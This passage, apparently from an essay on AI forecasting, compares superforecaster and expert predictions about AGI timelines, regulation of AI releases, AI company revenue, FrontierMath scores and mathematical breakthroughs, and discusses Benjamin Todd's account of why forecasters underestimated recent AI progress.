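In 2022 several teams thought AI research needed a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. The 2023 sceptics relied little on this doubt, since they gave powerful AI a 90% chance this century. Their argument about a long tail of tasks is similar to team 343's argument that the last few per cent are the hardest, and their argument that the world changes slowly applies a base rate to society instead of to AI research. Both arguments were therefore still in use in 2023, but mainly to explain why AI's effects would come late.

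In 2022, team 336 mentioned regulation only as a possibility. The next wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced no new AGI date but included a forecast on regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

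Panellists who expected this early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers taking effect in August 2026. Those who expected it late argued that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate a technology's use after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

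A ban on release would delay the use of AI more than its development, unless lost revenue also slowed the next training run. Expecting a ban would therefore explain low growth forecasts better than late AGI dates. The superforecasters still thought AI was likely to cause serious harm in the meantime. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

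### Forecasts made since 2025

Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress in their more recent short-run forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, joined LEAP in August 2025 and later checked his and others' forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

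The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath and expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best model scored 40% a year before then and 94% by September 2026.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The superforecasters gave their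 2047 date for AGI in the spring, before that result.

Todd blames much of his error on assuming reversion to the mean. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Team 337 had made the same kind of adjustment to algorithmic progress in 2022. This adjustment is sensible in most fields, but it produced forecasts of AI progress that were too low in both periods.

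These errors are as closely related as those in the XPT, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, they cover commercial use as well as test scores. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that cautious forecast has been right so far.
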